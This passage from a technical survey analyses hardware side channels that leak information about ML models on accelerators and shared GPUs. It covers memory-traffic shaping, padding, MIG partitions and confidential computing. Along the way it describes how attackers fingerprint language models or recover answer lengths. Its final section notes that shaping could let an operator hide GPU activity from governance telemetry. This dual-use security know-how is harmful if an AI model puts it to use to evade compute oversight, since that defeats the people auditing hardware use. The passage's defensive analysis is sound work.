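A more serious gap is that a bandwidth shaper doesn't hide addresses. The attacker in NeuroPlug reads unencrypted addresses on the memory bus, and can therefore count how often the accelerator reads each byte and how much other traffic separates a write from the next read of the same data. Against this attacker, a bandwidth shaper would also need encrypted addresses or oblivious RAM. Much of NeuroPlug's design would be unnecessary against a co-tenant, who never sees the addresses.

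### Matching the defence to the attacker

Retrained attackers have continued to defeat fixed disguises since 2025. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, tested one on a power side channel, in which a sensor on the same chip picks up voltage changes while the victim processes an image. Their defence used a fixed, public rule to replace each pixel value with a similar one that would draw a different amount of power. Attackers who retrained on the altered images regained accuracy with every type of classifier when the changes were largest, and the defence harmed the victim's own model more than it harmed the attacker. Etim, Erol and Szefer suggest randomising the changes, though an attacker might be able to average out the randomness if the victim processed the same image repeatedly.

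By contrast, a retrained attacker did no better than chance when Song and colleagues kept the victim's footprint constant. Like a shaper, that defence removes the variation the attacker measures. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of NeuroPlug or of a constant-rate shaper on an accelerator since 2025.

Software disguises are therefore reasonable against an attacker who has a library of ordinary traces and doesn't know about the disguise. They could deter casual fingerprinting on a rented GPU, where the tenant can't install a shaper. Trained delays suit defence against a co-tenant who gets only a few chances to observe each secret. For a camera or a car whose owner might probe the memory bus, NeuroPlug offers more than a bandwidth shaper alone, because it was designed for cases where the attacker can see addresses. A cloud tenant whose model answers thousands of requests faces attackers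 who can average many traces and retrain, so it needs traffic that doesn't depend on the model.

That tenant could still use NeuroPlug's compression to reduce the bandwidth that shaping needs. In the two-layer example, shrinking all the data by a factor of 2.52 would cut the rate needed for a 20-millisecond run from 4 GB/s to about 1.6 GB/s. Weights compress to the same size every time, so the compiler could plan for them. How well the results passed between layers compress depends on the input, so the shaper would have to allow for the worst case to keep the running time from revealing something about the user's picture.

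## Does shaping work for GPUs that serve large language models?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a constant-rate shaper on a GPU that serves a language model. The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who developed an attack in which a tenant on one GPU detects a model on another by timing reads from the host computer's memory. They tested two defences against it. One is a form of shaping that keeps the victim's footprint constant, and the other is partitioning, which puts the tenants on separate memory controllers.

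### Padding the footprint

The attacker's delays depend on the victim's footprint (the number of distinct memory pages it touches), so Song and colleagues made the victim touch extra pages. In their test, the victim held one of two secrets, and the attacker had to work out which. One secret gave the victim a small footprint and the other a large one. In the table, 0.5 is the score expected from random guessing. The control row shows the scores when both secrets produced identical workloads.

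| Padding | Separation of the two secrets | Accuracy of a retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 64 MiB | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 256 MiB | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Control | 0.55 | 0.49 |

With 256 MiB of padding, even an attacker who had retrained on traces collected under the defence did no better than chance. But the test had only about 33 trials per condition, and the 95% interval for the retrained attacker's accuracy runs from 0.35 to 0.56. If the true accuracy were 0.56, a majority vote over about 185 independent observations of the same secret would be right 95% of the time.

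Padding also makes the victim's bandwidth easier to measure. Each extra gigabyte per second slowed the attacker's reads by about 1 nanosecond with a footprint of 8 MiB, and by 3.8 nanoseconds with 128 MiB. A padded victim whose write rate varied by 2 GB/s could therefore shift the reads by more than the 6 nanoseconds that revealed a real language model. For this reason, Song and colleagues warn that a constant footprint is not enough on its own.

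The test didn't include the attack on output length, which measures how long the reads stay slow. Padding might make that attack easier, because a larger footprint slows the attacker's reads more. Padding that starts and stops with each answer would therefore mark the answer's beginning and end. To hide the length, the victim would have to keep writing between answers, at the same rate and over the same number of pages.

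Song and colleagues did not measure the overhead of padding on a production workload, but their traffic figures allow a rough estimate. The SGLang server they attacked wrote a steady 6 GB/s to host memory while generating text. A shaper that held this rate and cycled through 256 MiB would revisit each page about every 45 milliseconds. It would need few fake writes while the model generates an answer, because the real traffic is already steady. But if the model were generating only a quarter of the time, running the shaper continuously would quadruple the writes.

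Shrinking the footprint might add less overhead than padding it. The leak levels off at about 24 MiB, which is 6,144 pages of the usual 4 KiB but only 12 pages of 2 MiB. Larger pages should leave the attacker far fewer address lookups to notice, without adding fake traffic. Song and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it properly. They tried larger pages on the processor's side and saw no change, but could not confirm that the GPU's transfers used them. Larger pages would also only weaken the signal, so they wouldn't provide indistinguishability.

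### Separating tenants in host memory

The second defence works because a victim on a different memory controller barely affects the attacker's reads. Song and colleagues got almost the same result after moving the attacker to the server's other processor, which suggests the result doesn't depend on one particular GPU.

This defence needs no fake traffic, and an operator can apply it by choosing where each tenant runs. Its main limit is the number of controllers. The server in this test had six GPUs but only two processor sockets, each with its own memory, so under this rule it could host only two tenants who don't trust each other. The rule also has to cover tenants without GPUs, because an ordinary program on the processor could detect a GPU's writes. Song and colleagues did not measure how much speed or capacity an operator would lose.

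An operator may also be able to avoid the leak by having the model write to host memory in short bursts at a low average rate, as the vLLM server did. In another test, four such workloads running together still leaked nothing, although their combined writes kept the link busy 68% of the time.

Song and colleagues found no leak below 2 GB/s in a single run on a rented server, but that rate is not a safe limit for other machines. On their own workstation, they could detect a small model that wrote only 500 MB/s, and they detected a larger one, which wrote 800 to 960 MB/s, much more reliably.

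A constant-rate shaper would remove the bursts that may have protected vLLM. At the same average of 8 GB/s, artificial traffic slowed the attacker's reads by 2.2 nanoseconds when it ran a quarter of the time and by 4.5 nanoseconds when it ran continuously. The larger slowdown does no harm if the shaper never stops, but a shaper that runs only while the model is answering could expose the length of answers that the unshaped server would have hidden.

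### Leaks that don't depend on memory traffic

A shaper protects only the resource whose use it controls, and GPU tenants share many others. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes a leak between MIG instances, the partitions of a divided NVIDIA GPU. The leak comes from memory barriers, commands that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On an H100, launching a kernel triggers a barrier that slightly slows a particular kind of read in every other instance, even though each instance has its own part of the cache. An attacker can therefore detect when the victim launches kernels.

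From the pattern of launches, an attacker could identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94%. For one small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the attacker could also recover the exact number of output tokens 97.4% of the time, for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. The attack requires the victim to handle one request at a time. Gu and colleagues argue that this is common on MIG instances, which suit lightly used models.

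Fake memory requests would not hide these launches. Gu and colleagues suggest that the victim rent a second instance to issue barriers at random, but an attacker might average out the randomness over many runs. Issuing barriers on a fixed schedule would be closer to shaping, but the real launches would also have to fit the schedule. Merging the model's many short kernels into a few long ones is another option, but it takes a lot of engineering and is especially hard for software that relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

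Power management can also leak information. *GATEBLEED*, by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, examines AMX, a matrix unit built into Intel processors. To save power, the processor shuts the unit down in stages when it is idle. An operation takes about 50 cycles if the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 if it has been idle long enough. A program on the same core can therefore time one of its own operations to learn how recently the victim used the unit.

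One victim was a model that sends each input to one of two experts, or sub-networks, of different depths. Kalyanapu and colleagues assumed that its owner had padded the shorter path with empty instructions so that every input took the same total time. The attack still worked because the matrix unit powered down during the padding. The attack identified the expert every time when the two differed by at least eight layers, but only 46% of the time when they differed by two, so it would probably fail against experts of equal size.

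Fake work therefore has to use the same hardware as the real work it imitates. Dummy matrix operations would keep the AMX unit active, but would use up to 12% more power. A similar problem could arise on a GPU if a shaper kept the memory busy while the arithmetic units were idle, though nobody has shown this.

Models that span several GPUs also exchange data over links such as NVLink, where Zhang and colleagues found leaks. A shaper on each GPU's memory would leave that traffic unchanged. Han and Talbot point out more generally that people can judge a defence's coverage only against known channels, and researchers have kept finding new ones.

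### Partitions and dedicated machines

MIG already provides much of the protection that a memory shaper would give against another tenant on the same GPU. Each instance gets its own compute units, cache slices, memory controllers and DRAM channels, so one tenant's loads shouldn't delay another's. MIG doesn't need fake requests, but an idle tenant's bandwidth goes unused.

MIG is less flexible than a shaper. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) notes that MIG is available only on certain data-centre and workstation GPUs, that its partitions come in fixed sizes, and that an operator has to pause running workloads to change the partitions.

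Most of MIG's known leaks involve hardware or software that NVIDIA did not divide between instances. *PAGE404* reports the page-migration leak and cites earlier work showing that instances share a cache of address translations. It proposes giving each instance its own migration counters and isolating the driver. A version of NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software gives each tenant a separate driver, but it doesn't yet support the Arm processor in the GH200. Those drivers also depend on a shared manager on the host, which might itself leak.

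Time-slicing, where users take turns on the whole GPU, isn't a safe substitute. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a side-channel attack that exploits time-sliced scheduling.

GPUGuard, a research design from 2019, tries to avoid the waste of permanent partitions by separating programs only when it detects signs of a contention attack. This works only if it recognises the attack in time. *PAGE404* notes that detectors based on GPU performance counters are unlikely to notice an attacker in another MIG instance, because each instance has its own counters. The attack through host memory would also be hard to detect. A victim generated 3.06 tokens a second whether or not Song and colleagues were timing their reads. The extra memory load their attack sometimes needs would be easier to notice.

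Giving a tenant the whole machine removes every leak that needs a co-tenant, including those nobody has found yet. It does not stop the operator from observing the traffic. The amount of capacity wasted depends mostly on the size of the model. A model that fills all the GPUs in a server wastes little, while a small model that needs a seventh of one GPU would leave almost all of the machine idle. Shaping is therefore most useful for small models, which are also the most likely to share a GPU.

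### What confidential GPUs hide

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode protects a tenant's data from the cloud operator and other tenants. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU encrypts everything it exchanges with the CPU. The mode's stated goals are to stop the host from reading or changing data and code, and to prevent basic probes on the buses from exposing them.

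They discuss side channels through remote-management controllers, debugging ports and performance counters, but not what someone could learn from contention or the volume of traffic. None of the protections they describe adds fake transfers, so someone watching the link between the processor and the GPU could probably still see when encrypted data moves and how much.

Confidential mode limits who shares the GPU. NVIDIA's earlier H100 white paper described sharing one GPU among several confidential virtual machines, but Gu and colleagues could not test this because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combined MIG with confidential computing. The release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) list only two arrangements, which assign either a single GPU or all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine. In both arrangements, no other tenant competes for the GPU's own memory.

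With a single GPU, tenants could still share the host's memory, as in the attack by Song and colleagues. Confidential mode might incidentally weaken that attack, because it usually passes data through a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that holds the encrypted copy. Song and colleagues found no signal from transfers through a staging buffer, though they tested without confidential mode. If confidential mode also reuses a small buffer, it would keep the footprint small. But the processor has to copy the data in and out of the buffer, which adds memory traffic. Newer Blackwell systems can encrypt the link directly and skip the buffer for speed, which would remove any such benefit.

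NVIDIA reports minimal overhead from confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs, in tests serving the Qwen 3.5 model with prompts and answers of various lengths. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-native performance "even in shared or cloud environments". These results cover encryption and isolation, so any overhead from shaping would be extra. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders may find it hard to check what confidential computing hides.

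### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A shaper could also control the traffic between a GPU and its own memory. This would help mainly when tenants share a GPU without MIG, because otherwise they don't compete for the same memory. The estimates below are inferred from hardware specifications and model sizes, since nobody seems to have measured such a shaper.

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, doing a lot of arithmetic for each weight it loads. It then writes the answer one token at a time, loading the weights again for each token. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured both phases on an H100. The main matrix multiplications ran the GPU's processing pipelines at 92% of their peak rate on average while reading a new prompt, but at 9.4% while writing, when memory bandwidth was the limit.

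Their GPU can do 835 trillion operations a second and load 3.9 TB/s from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 16 GB of weights. Reading a prompt of 2,048 tokens takes about 33 trillion operations, or 39 milliseconds, and loading the weights once in that time needs only 0.41 TB/s. Generating each answer token then takes 4.1 milliseconds at the full 3.9 TB/s. The table applies the earlier cost formula to two shaping rates, counting only the weights and assuming that the GPU reaches its peak speeds.

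| Shaping rate | Length of answer | Running time | Fake share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 TB/s | 10 tokens | 0.08 s | 44% |
| 3.9 TB/s | 256 tokens | 1.09 s | 3% |
| 1 TB/s | 10 tokens | 0.20 s | 12% |
| 1 TB/s | 256 tokens | 4.14 s | 0.6% |

At the full rate, almost all the fake traffic falls in the first phase, so it matters a lot for short answers but very little for long ones. Lowering the rate saves little traffic on a long answer and makes the answer nearly four times slower, so the full rate looks better for a chatbot that writes long replies. However, the full rate would leave no memory bandwidth for other tenants, and a shaper that ran continuously would use all the bandwidth even if the model sat idle half the time.

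Loading later weights early, as Obsidian does, would not save much here, because one layer of this model has over 400 MB of weights and the H100's largest cache holds 60 MB. A server with many users could instead process one user's prompt while generating answers for others, which would fill some slots with real loads instead of fake ones.

The traffic while reading a prompt also depends on what the server has seen before. If it has kept its earlier work on most of the prompt, it processes only the last few tokens. Siavashi and colleagues found that the matrix multiplications in one such case ran at 8% to 11% of peak, much as they do during writing. An observer might therefore learn whether a prompt was new. A constant rate would hide the change in bandwidth, but the reading phase would still be shorter than for a new prompt.

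### Work the compiler can't predict

A language model's memory traffic, unlike an image classifier's, depends on what people ask and how the model answers, so a compiler can't plan all of it in advance.

#### Answer length

Running the shaper for as long as the longest permitted answer would take hides an answer's length completely but wastes a lot of bandwidth. In the example above, a 20-token answer takes 0.12 seconds, but with a limit of 256 tokens the shaper would run for 1.09 seconds, about nine times as long. The user could still receive the answer on time, but the GPU's memory would stay busy.

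Rounding answers up to 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens would add much less overhead. The 20-token answer would occupy the memory for 0.17 seconds, and an observer would learn at most 2 bits about the length of each answer. This might not hide refusals, though, because most short refusals would fall into the shortest group.

#### Batching

Servers usually generate answers for several users at once, loading the weights once per step for the whole batch. Each user also has a key-value cache, which the model reads for every new token. For Llama-3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model in the tests by Siavashi and colleagues, this cache takes 128 KiB per token. Eight users with 8,192 tokens each would add 8.6 GB to the 16 GB of weights read at each step, so a step would take 6.3 milliseconds instead of 4.1. Without shaping, the length of a step could therefore reveal roughly how much text the server was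 handling.

Batching can also hide some information from an attacker. A busy server with a full batch already uses memory almost continuously, so a shaper would have few gaps to fill. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who observes a batch can see when answers finish but can't reliably match each one to a prompt. Batching protects individual users better than it protects the service as a whole, because an observer could still tell when the service was busy.

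#### Expert routing

Some language models use only a few of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another of the models that Siavashi and colleagues tested, picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer. With one user, the choice changes which weights the GPU loads but not how many, so a shaper that fixed only the volume of traffic would have no extra variation to hide. The memory addresses would still depend on the text and would need separate protection.

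With eight users, the volume varies too. A layer loads 8 experts, or about 75 MB, if all the users need the same ones, and 64, or about 600 MB, if their choices don't overlap. To hide this variation, a shaper would have to allow for the largest case every time. The extra traffic might be modest, since random choices would use about 52 experts on average, but it would grow if users asked about similar things and their choices overlapped more, as they may.

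### Shaping and GPU monitoring

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways for an outside party to estimate whether someone is using a GPU heavily, for example to train a model in breach of a policy. The outside party sends the GPU small tasks and times the replies, which take longer when other work is contending for the hardware. A separate test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory or has to come from elsewhere.

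Monfared and colleagues aim to do this without trusting the GPU or its host. The parts of their method that depend on memory contention would probably work less well on a shaped GPU, because if fake requests keep the memory equally busy at all times, a slow reply is no longer evidence that the GPU is doing real work. An operator could even run a shaper to hide what the GPU is doing. Shaping would not hide everything, because other tasks in the proposal measure the arithmetic units, which fake memory requests don't occupy.
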